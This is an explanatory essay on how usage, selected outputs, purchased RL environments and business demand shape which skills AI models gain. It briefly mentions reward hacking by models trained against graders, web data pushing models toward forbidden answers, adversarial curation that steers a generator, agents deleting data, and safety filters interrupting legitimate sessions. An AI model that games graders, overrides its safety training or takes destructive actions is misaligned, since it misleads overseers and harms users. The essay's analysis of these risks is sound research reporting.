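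A simple case shows how demanding those conditions are. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and each group prefers one of them by a reward advantage of $d$. With a very large $K$, the first group's favourite settles at a share of

$$a = \frac{q\,(e^{d}+1) - 1}{e^{d}-1}$$

or disappears if this is negative. With an advantage of 0.5, a group that makes 40% of the selections ends up with only 9% of the answers, and a group that makes fewer than 38% ends up with none. With an advantage of 2, the 40% group keeps about 37%. A minority's taste survives only if each group strongly prefers its own favourite.

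The researchers found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10 images. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if the ten classes are equally common. Two groups of equal size gave an entropy of 1.10, and a 40/60 split gave 0.79. A 30/70 split gave only 0.04, about the same as a single preference. Five equal groups gave 1.69.

Companies select outputs too, since they filter training data before users see the next model. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) analysed a loop in which the company selects first and the public second. If the two share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the researchers conclude that the company decides which outputs remain possible and the public only chooses among them. That conclusion depends on how much priority the company's choices get. If the two selections simply followed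 each other under the large-$K$ formula, their rewards would add, and an output the company liked slightly less but the public liked much more would win.

### Five generations of planning puzzles

These theorems are about which outputs a model produces most often. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether selection can also improve a skill. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In Rovers, it plans how robots on Mars will analyse rocks, take pictures and send back the results. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid, where one wrong push can trap a box permanently.

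A program called VAL checked every plan. The team added the correct plans, along with the reasoning the model had written to reach them, to a collection of correct ones from earlier generations. If a puzzle had several correct solutions, the team kept only the one with the shortest plan. The team then fine-tuned the model on the collection, gave the new version the same puzzles, and repeated the process for five generations. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved over three runs.

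| Domain (1,000 puzzles each) | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

The gains are large, but the fifth generation still solved only about 10% to 21% of the puzzles, and most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The models also became more reliable. In Rovers, for example, the number of puzzles solved in all three runs rose from 1 with the original model to 105 with the fifth generation.

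Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The model may have learned to combine short solutions into longer ones. But Corrêa and colleagues don't report whether the original model could have found the long plans with, say, 64 attempts at each puzzle, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is new skill rather than better use of existing skill.

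Selection explains most of the improvement, but not all. When the team trained on all 4,017 Blocksworld outputs, right or wrong, the number of solved puzzles still rose from 52 to 79. The researchers think the model got better at following instructions and at the formal language of the puzzles. Training on only the correct solutions, of which there were 356, raised the number to 154.

### Why training on successes is reinforcement learning

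Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on correct outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the same policy gradient formula as Cursor's Tab model. Suppose the model writes $N$ outputs, of which $N_+$ are correct. Give each correct output a reward $R$ of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. REINFORCE then changes the model's parameters in the direction

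$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;=\; \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The incorrect outputs contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The term in brackets is the direction in which ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs would move the model. The fraction $N_+/N$ affects only the size of the step. If 52 of 1,000 plans are correct, REINFORCE moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, with a step 5.2% as large.

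The proof also covers solutions from earlier generations. Each gets an extra weight equal to its probability under the older model divided by its probability under the current one. A correct solution that the current model has almost stopped producing therefore counts for more than one it produces often.

An incorrect plan gets a reward of zero, whereas Tab got a negative reward when a programmer rejected its suggestion. Selection therefore never directly penalizes a particular mistake, which only becomes rarer as correct outputs become more common. Keeping the shortest plan also adds a preference for brevity that the 0-or-1 reward leaves out, so the puzzle models were trained to be both correct and brief.

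A company that writes its own reward can inspect it and change it when something goes wrong, as Cursor did with Composer, but nobody can do this with the combined posting habits of millions of people. Corrêa and colleagues warn that an implicit reward could conflict with safety training. For example, if people post a chatbot's forbidden answers more often than its refusals, training on web data would push the next model towards giving them.

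### Forum users are not puzzle checkers

VAL checks exactly whether a plan is correct, but people posting on a forum often can't tell whether an answer is. Suppose the users in the earlier example rarely noticed broken formulas and posted 8% of them instead of 1%. Only 65% of the posted formulas would then work, compared with 60% of all the chatbot's formulas, so selection would barely help. People also post answers for reasons other than correctness, for instance because an answer is funny or flatters them.

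The puzzle models also trained on written reasoning, which people seldom post. A forum post usually contains the finished formula, so the next model trains on the result without the reasoning behind it. This could make learning from posts harder than the experiment suggests.

The team also trained and tested on the same puzzles, so later generations had already seen solutions to some of them. They evidently didn't memorise all of those solutions, because the fifth Blocksworld model had trained on solutions to 356 different puzzles and solved only 154 puzzles. Still, the results don't show how well it would do on puzzles that no earlier generation had solved or attempted.

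Finally, the experiment used a small model and fine-tuned it only on selected solutions. In a large developer's training data, chatbot answers from the web are mixed with human writing and the output of many other models, which weakens the effect of any one group of users. Developers can also train directly on tasks that a program can check, as Cursor does, instead of waiting for users to post solutions. The answers users choose to post probably matter more for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as the style of an explanation. The theorems describe something close to this effect, but nobody has measured it in a commercial model.

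### Model collapse

Without selection, training on earlier models' outputs can make new models worse. In *model collapse*, each generation trains on the unfiltered outputs of the previous one, and rare kinds of output gradually disappear. Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on the planning experiment, described this with other researchers in 2024.

Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs uses an unusual but valid method, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those outputs. The chance that none of them uses the method is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the next model has no example of the method to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to bring it back.

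Training on the outputs users select can preserve rare outputs that users like, but it makes unpopular ones disappear faster. Successive models can therefore lose variety while their average quality improves, and a company that tracks only the average may not notice.

Corrêa and colleagues ran their experiment for up to ten generations and saw no clear signs of collapse, but they don't know whether selection prevents or only delays it. Their models also trained on solutions from all earlier generations, which probably helped. Falahati and colleagues cite evidence that adding new outputs to old data can prevent collapse, while replacing the old data speeds it up.

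### Sabotage and changing tastes

Some people may select outputs in order to do harm. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Suppose a fraction $\phi$ of the selections follow the saboteurs' reward $\tilde{r}$ instead of the ordinary users' reward $r$. With a very large $K$, the average of $e^r$ then changes in one round by

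$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\text{Var}[e^r]}{E[e^r]} + \phi\,\frac{\text{Cov}[e^r, e^{\tilde r}]}{E[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first part, from ordinary users, is never negative. The second part, from saboteurs, is positive if they tend to like the same outputs as everyone else, and the model then keeps improving for its users. If their tastes are opposed to those of other users, the second part is negative and may outweigh the first.

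In Wei and Zhang's experiment, simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes from best to worst. When an attack reversed the 20% of users' judgements chosen to do the most harm, the generator made mostly images from the lowest-ranked classes. Reversing a random 20% did less damage. Adding real images limited the drift by bringing the generator closer to the original mix of classes, but no closer to what users wanted.

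Users' tastes can also change because of what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting in which users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after every round. If the model trains only on selected outputs, any kind of output can take over completely, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences. Users would by then like that kind of output, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the loss of variety.

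The researchers trained the same image generator for 20 rounds in separate runs with different simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. This is a small example of usage steering a model, since only the users differed between runs. The experiment shows a change in what the generator usually drew, but it didn't test whether either version became better at drawing.

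The experiment is weaker evidence about changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and varying this rate didn't change the overall pattern. Users with fixed tastes would probably have produced the same two results.

When 90% of the training images were real, the classes stayed about equally common regardless of which one users initially preferred. The team also wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when half of the training data was real images drawn evenly from all ten classes, but they stayed above 8% when only a third was real and an algorithm chose those images to protect the four classes. Developers may therefore need less real data if they concentrate it on what users neglect.

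### Outputs that train other companies' models

A developer can also deliberately train a model on another model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The developer can send a stronger model many prompts and collect the answers, without waiting for anyone to post them. These answers still reflect earlier selection because the stronger model learned partly from its own users' choices, so people who use ChatGPT may influence a model they have never tried.

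This may not help the other model's users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's outputs. In an isolated loop like Ferbach's, more selection brings a model closer to what its users want. With two connected models, it can have the opposite effect. In a simulation with simple mathematical models, when the connection was weak, increasing the selection for one model improved both models. When the connection was strong, the first model still improved but the second got worse. One possible cause is that the two models' users have conflicting tastes. If one image generator's users like warm colours and another's like cool ones, each warm image the second generator learns from moves it away from what its own users want.

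## How demand sets the skills that laboratories train

An AI company can respond to its customers' needs without training on their conversations. It can look at what people use its models for, find where the models fail and write a test that shows the failure. It can then buy or build similar practice tasks, train the next model on them and advertise the result to the same customers. OpenAI's hiring of former bankers to build Excel models may be an example. This approach probably matters most for business customers, because AI companies want their revenue but generally don't train on their conversations.

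### Choosing which uses to improve

In its February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic said it had optimised its new model "somewhat less" for competition problems in maths and computer science and moved effort towards tasks that better reflect how businesses use language models. It released Claude Code as a preview on the same day, partly to learn how programmers used Claude and to improve later models accordingly. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement how much effort it had moved, and the new model still did well in maths when it reasoned at length.

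In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* highlighted better performance in "three of ChatGPT's most common uses: writing, coding, and health". But programming made up a small share of the personal messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, so a company that ranked uses only by number of ChatGPT messages would probably not have put coding in its top three.

A simple calculation shows why a rare kind of request can matter more than a common one. Suppose customers make $n$ requests of some kind each month, each extra success is worth $v$ to the company, and a given training budget would raise the success rate by $\Delta$. The expected monthly gain is

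$$n \times v \times \Delta$$

In an invented example, a company's model receives ten million recipe requests, and training would raise its success rate on them by 5 percentage points. If each extra success is worth a tenth of a cent, the company gains 500 dollars. The model also receives 200,000 requests from businesses to repair spreadsheets, and spending the same budget on these would raise its success rate by 10 points. At 50 cents per extra success, the company gains 10,000 dollars. It would therefore do better to spend the budget on spreadsheets, although people ask for recipes 50 times as often.

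Usage affected which of OpenAI's models answered a question. GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a quick model and one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. If people with broken spreadsheets kept switching to the slower model, the router could learn to send such questions there immediately. Those users would then get better repairs, even though neither model had changed.

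### From a failure to a test

Once a company has chosen a use for its model, it needs to know exactly where the model goes wrong. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that looks for such failures in financial work. Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition. Working deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, basing them on real transactions. The best model scored 51% on average.

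In one task, an agent had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal changed along the way, so the agent had to find the latest instructions and change nothing else. Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later message had replaced. Halluminate turns failures like these into RL environments and sells them to AI laboratories. Its chief executive told Shao that four of the top five closed-model laboratories in the US were paying customers.

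This is an efficient way to find out what to train, but it makes the benchmark less useful afterwards, because Halluminate both writes the benchmark and sells training material for it. If a customer's next model scores 70%, it may have become better at acquisitions in general, or mainly at the kinds of task Halluminate writes. A test by someone who sold nothing to the laboratory would help show which.

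Mercor, a larger supplier of expert data, builds tests for businesses from their own workflows and sells training data and environments to laboratories. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that laboratories want models that do economically valuable work, and that businesses have the clearest picture of that work. He adds that what Mercor learns from one group of customers helps it serve the other. He doesn't say that businesses' private data go to the laboratories. But a bank whose chats OpenAI isn't allowed to train on could still influence OpenAI's models if Mercor learned from the bank which tasks were worth training models to do.

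OpenAI used wages rather than chat logs to choose the occupations for GDPval, its test of professional work. The test covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, chosen because they have high total wages and involve mostly computer work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

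GDPval tests models on tasks that employers pay people to do, so it can include work that nobody has yet asked ChatGPT to do. It leaves out most of what people do with their personal ChatGPT accounts, because most of that use is unrelated to work. A parent who wants help with a child's bedtime may still benefit from a model that writes better reports, but only because some skills carry over.

### Buying practice tasks

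In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build RL environments. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, and the model has to make a table of revenue by region from raw data. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Most tasks cost between 200 and 2,000 dollars. A simple copy of a website costs about 20,000 dollars, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace messaging service Slack, at about 300,000. A laboratory that bought the complex copy and 300 tasks at 1,000 dollars each would pay about 600,000 dollars. Mechanize, another company in this market, estimates that a laboratory spends about 2,400 dollars on compute for each task during training, which would add 720,000 dollars. A cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore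 waste more money in training than the laboratory saved by buying it.

A task also has to be the right difficulty. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model tries the same task many times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which says how strongly training should reinforce it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If one attempt out of 64 succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the success has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13. Training therefore strongly reinforces the successful attempt. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

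Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but at a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 6%. So customers' complaints, like their thumbs-up, are most useful when the model already occasionally succeeds at the task.

One interviewee also suggested an upper limit: dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. That makes sense for getting the most learning out of a budget, but a shopkeeper won't be happy with a yearly total that is wrong three times in ten. Training on harder tasks may fix the remaining errors indirectly. If it doesn't, the model could go on to difficult financial work while remaining unreliable at simple sums.

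Suppliers also have to keep up with the models. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that its environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful, which works out to 8 to 16 times as complex over two years. Wu is estimating the need for a product he sells, but his estimate fits the arithmetic above, because old tasks soon become too easy for a better model.

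### Valuable work that a program can grade

Maths and coding came first in this market because their answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported fast growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told them that laboratories care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Maths tasks are cheap to make, but another founder said training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities, and one interviewee thought their share might be shrinking.

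Training rewards what a grader can measure, which affects what customers get. Unit tests give the same reward to every program that passes, even though some are much easier to maintain and customers may prefer those. Laboratories can have another model grade quality against written criteria, but the model in training may then learn to score well without writing better code, a problem known as reward hacking. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment.

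The software a model practises on also depends on which companies cooperate. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with the shopping and payment companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create tasks, though the details aren't public. Many people would like an agent to shop on Amazon, but Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, so a laboratory would have to train the agent on a copy.

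A supplier can sell the same task to several laboratories, and a buyer who wants it exclusively pays four or five times as much. Shared tasks probably make competing models more alike. If Anthropic's customers struggle with invoices and a supplier builds tasks in response, OpenAI can buy those tasks too. Its next model may then get better at invoices even if none of its own users complained.

### How much laboratories spend

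In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on RL environments over the following year. This figure, which Barber and Denain cite, is the most widely quoted, but it describes discussions rather than actual spending. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic spent tens of millions a year with coding and computer-use suppliers, and projected that total spending by laboratories would grow three to five times into 2026. If Anthropic's spending had started at 50 million dollars and grown at that rate, it would have reached 150 to 250 million. Neither estimate shows what Anthropic spent on the environments its own staff built.

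Later figures from Mercor suggest that the wider market for expert work has become very large. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the company had gross revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or roughly 560 million dollars, came from companies that make foundation models. These figures aren't comparable with the Wing estimate because Mercor sells human-written data as well as environments.

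Investors expect continued demand for simulated workplaces where agents can practise. Foody describes Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, whose team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Another startup, Plato, has raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, and its backers include Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

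Laboratories still spend far more on compute than on training tasks. Barber and Denain project that OpenAI will spend about 19 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2026. The full billion dollars that Anthropic discussed spending on tasks would be about 5% of that. But spending on tasks can still have a large effect on which skills a model gains, because the tasks determine what much of the reinforcement learning compute is used for.

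### What companies advertise

By 2026, office work was prominent in launch announcements. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* promoted the model for financial analysis, documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It reported a lead of about 144 Elo points over GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

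$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

or about 70% for a lead of 144.

OpenAI aimed its September 2026 model, Astra, at the same buyers. *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as "built for all the work businesses need to get done". The company trained it to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which lowers the bill for customers who pay by the token. It also tested Astra on business accidents, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, and found that it caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

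Some customer demands have little to do with skills. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists price, data retention and safeguards as the feedback the company set out to address. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the usual pattern for a release, with a smarter model no longer enough by itself. Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% and made its cybersecurity filter interrupt far fewer legitimate sessions. Neither change requires the model to learn anything, although programmers who now get answers to their security questions may well think the model has improved.

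Safeguards also affect benchmark scores. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 17.1% for Fable 5. But Fable 5 got a zero on any task that triggered its safeguards, so part of the gain may come from safeguards being triggered less often.

Fable 5.2 improved again, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents it as a model for coding, science and finance. The gains were wider than that:

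| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 37.3 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 28.6 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 |
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
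| Difficult exam questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 |

Robotics rose most, though the page mentions it only at the end of a paragraph on design. Points on different tests aren't equally hard to gain, so we can't tell from the ranking of gains where Anthropic spent its money. But the ranking does show that launch text is a poor guide to training priorities, because a company can train a generally better model and then choose which improvements to advertise. Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 is stronger evidence because it describes a decision made during training.

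Google competes for the same work, and its Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest AutomationBench score in Anthropic's own comparison, at 53.9%. Meta's character chatbots serve a different business, so the team behind them focused more on making them enjoyable to talk to than on training them for office tasks such as spreadsheets.

### Training on votes from a chat arena

For a while, laboratories also paid close attention to the visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies used to cite when they launched models, and the requests show what visitors tend to ask.

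In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how useful those requests are as training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. With no arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a fixed test made from arena requests. It won 42.7% with 30% arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, didn't improve.

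This is some of the most direct evidence that a record of use can change the next model's results. But Arena-Hard resembles the arena data by design, and another model judges the answers. The fine-tuned model probably learned what arena visitors ask for and what a good answer looks like, but gained little new knowledge.

Access to the data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, its model will look better than it is, because some versions score well by luck.

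The arena's operators promised stricter rules in April 2025, after Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. Since then, tests of paid work have replaced arena scores in much of the laboratories' advertising. Anthropic's comparison tables for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 contain no chat-arena score. The table for 5.1 includes CursorBench, which Cursor built around real programming work, and the table for 5.2 includes the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Laboratories can train towards these tests too, by buying tasks that resemble them. But to score well, a model has to produce a working program or a finished project, which is harder to do with a pleasing style alone.

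### Staff as customers

Laboratories' own employees use the models before anyone else, and their needs differ from the public's. When Anthropic released Claude Code, it called the tool "indispensable for our team", especially for debugging and reorganising large programs. OpenAI gave its staff Astra weeks before the launch. Its engineers used the model to find a memory problem that was slowing Codex sessions in a test environment, and the fix cut the delay in each turn by a factor of 25.

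An employee's complaint can have more effect than a customer's. The employee may sit near the people who train the model, can explain the fault in technical terms and may be able to write a test for it the same day. Anthropic lists employees' use of unreleased models among its sources of training data. Laboratories also have direct expertise in fields such as AI research, as Barber and Denain found, so they build some environments themselves and don't need to hire anyone to explain the work.

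All this favours coding and machine learning. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for research in which the model tries a change, measures the result and tries again, and gives raising machine learning scores as an example. Many scientists and engineers outside the company also want models that can do this. But a laboratory would have reason to train this skill even if it had no customers, because it speeds up work on the next model. By contrast, few of its researchers keep a small shop's books, and those who notice a wrong yearly total probably correct it without pursuing the problem further.

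Feedback on models could shift further towards staff. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, only its own employees and perhaps some approved partners would react to its best model. Anthropic already limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

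The public would still have some influence. Its requests to older models would remain useful as prompts, and a company that hoped to sell a smaller version later would still care about spreadsheet skills. But a model that never goes on sale doesn't have to please buyers. Its value would come mostly from the research and engineering it did inside the company, so the company would have less reason to spend training money on bookkeeping.

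### Whether companies follow demand or create it

Companies also shape what customers ask for. Few people could ask a chatbot to work on a project overnight before a model could do it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its executive Dianne Penn told Fortune that the model was "really expanding the use cases", including long projects that could run while the customer slept, and recommended giving it the most challenging work (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic now advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks and keep Fable 5.2 for hard technical ones. If the company later finds that people mostly use Fable for hard technical work, that will be partly because it advised them to.

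Laboratories also chose many of the skills they first trained because programs could check the results. Models became good at code, programmers paid for them, and coding became an important business. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at 2.5 billion dollars and its share of the business coding market at 54%. That revenue gives Anthropic a reason to keep training the skill, but it doesn't show that customer demand led to the original choice.

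Programmers had some influence before Claude Code existed. By Anthropic's account, its Sonnet models had been developers' favourites since June 2024, eight months before Claude Code came out. So the company seems to have noticed a use that was already growing and then made it much larger. That is consistent with the training arithmetic. Customers can show a company which partly working skill is worth improving, but when a model can't do a job at all, they have little to react to, and someone at the company has to guess whether the skill will be worth training.

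Telling the two apart in a particular case requires knowing whether the company ordered training tasks before or after customers began asking for the skill. Laboratories keep these orders secret, partly because the orders reveal what each laboratory is working on. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, several laboratories mostly stopped using the supplier Scale AI after its deal with Meta, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most.

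## How well usage predicts which capabilities improve

Laboratories keep their orders for training tasks secret, so a forecaster might look instead at what people do with today's models. For example, writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, which raises the question of whether it will be among the skills that improve most in the next version. A new model is usually better than its predecessor at almost everything, largely because of more compute and better algorithms. Usage might still help to predict the model's capability profile, meaning which skills will improve more than the rest.

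### Most scores rise together

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects. A model's rank in maths is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding. These figures are somewhat inflated because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test.

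In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how far such a measure can predict a score that the forecaster hasn't seen. Zhu took 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks for agents. Each of those four in turn was hidden and predicted from other information:

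| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three separate factors from the other eleven | 81% |

Knowing a model's strengths and weaknesses as well as its average score improved the predictions by only four percentage points. It made the predictions worse when they came from methods based on decision trees. A forecaster who knows how good the next model will be overall can therefore predict most of its scores without usage data.

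Usage could have a large effect even if scores on different benchmarks rise together, because demand that all companies share would look like general capability. If every laboratory's customers want working spreadsheets and every laboratory trains for them, spreadsheet scores will rise on all new models, along with scores for other skills. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves and lifts every skill. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Usage matters much more in the contingent world because developers have to choose which skills to work on.

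### What sets Claude apart

Besides general capability, Epoch AI found one other pattern in the scores, barely distinguishable from noise. Models at one end were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five most extreme were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Epoch AI saw this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not also made its models exceptional at maths.

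Epoch AI has since measured such differences by subject. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

The expected score depends on how far the model's capability, $C_m$, exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark, $D_b$. The larger $\alpha_b$ is, the more sharply scores rise with capability. For a maths index, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark values fixed and re-estimates $C_m$ from maths scores alone. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. The method forces every subject to improve at the same overall pace, so it can show that Claude is weak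 in maths for its level, but not that maths is improving faster than coding.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general level would suggest. Claude's weakness in maths may be disappearing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

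This profile fits what Anthropic said in February 2025 about moving effort from competition maths to business tasks. But the dates count against a simple theory in which usage came first. The two 2024 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 are first on Epoch AI's list of the most Claude-like models, and both came out before that statement and before Claude Code. Programmers may have chosen Claude because it already had an unusual profile.

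Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, used just two benchmarks to compare 34 models from ten companies. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. Across the models, the expected science score was

$$0.513 \times \text{coding score} + 46.4$$

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 in coding, so its expected science score was 87.9. It scored 91.3, which was 3.4 points higher. Google's models were on average 5.5 points above their expected science scores, and Anthropic's were 6.9 points below.

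Forecasting from such averages would be risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below its expected score, while Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, was above its own. Over four releases, the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 11.2 points above to 4.7 below. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science when it used more compute to answer, with no further training. A forecaster who didn't know about the extra compute might credit the change to what OpenAI's users had been asking for.

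### Why maths moved faster than computer use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is roughly

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log_2 h - \log_2 t]\big)$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is often about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete a ten-minute task about 88% of the time. With a horizon of two minutes, it would succeed only about 20% of the time.

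AI time horizons differed widely between fields in early 2025, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for science questions, contest maths and programming ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, taking about 20 months to double its horizon.

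Usage would have been a poor guide to these results. Contest maths has few paying customers, but its horizon doubled about every three months. Many businesses want an agent that can operate their office software, but that skill was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one computer-use benchmark, so a model could understand a request and still fail. Tesla improved most slowly, even though it could learn from many customers' cars. Driving differs too much from office work for a clean comparison, but Tesla's case shows that a lot of usage data doesn't guarantee fast progress.

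Horizons have since become much longer, and METR (2026) estimated that the software horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. But the measurements are still too imprecise to detect small effects of usage. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether customers' requests had made the model 20% better at long tasks.

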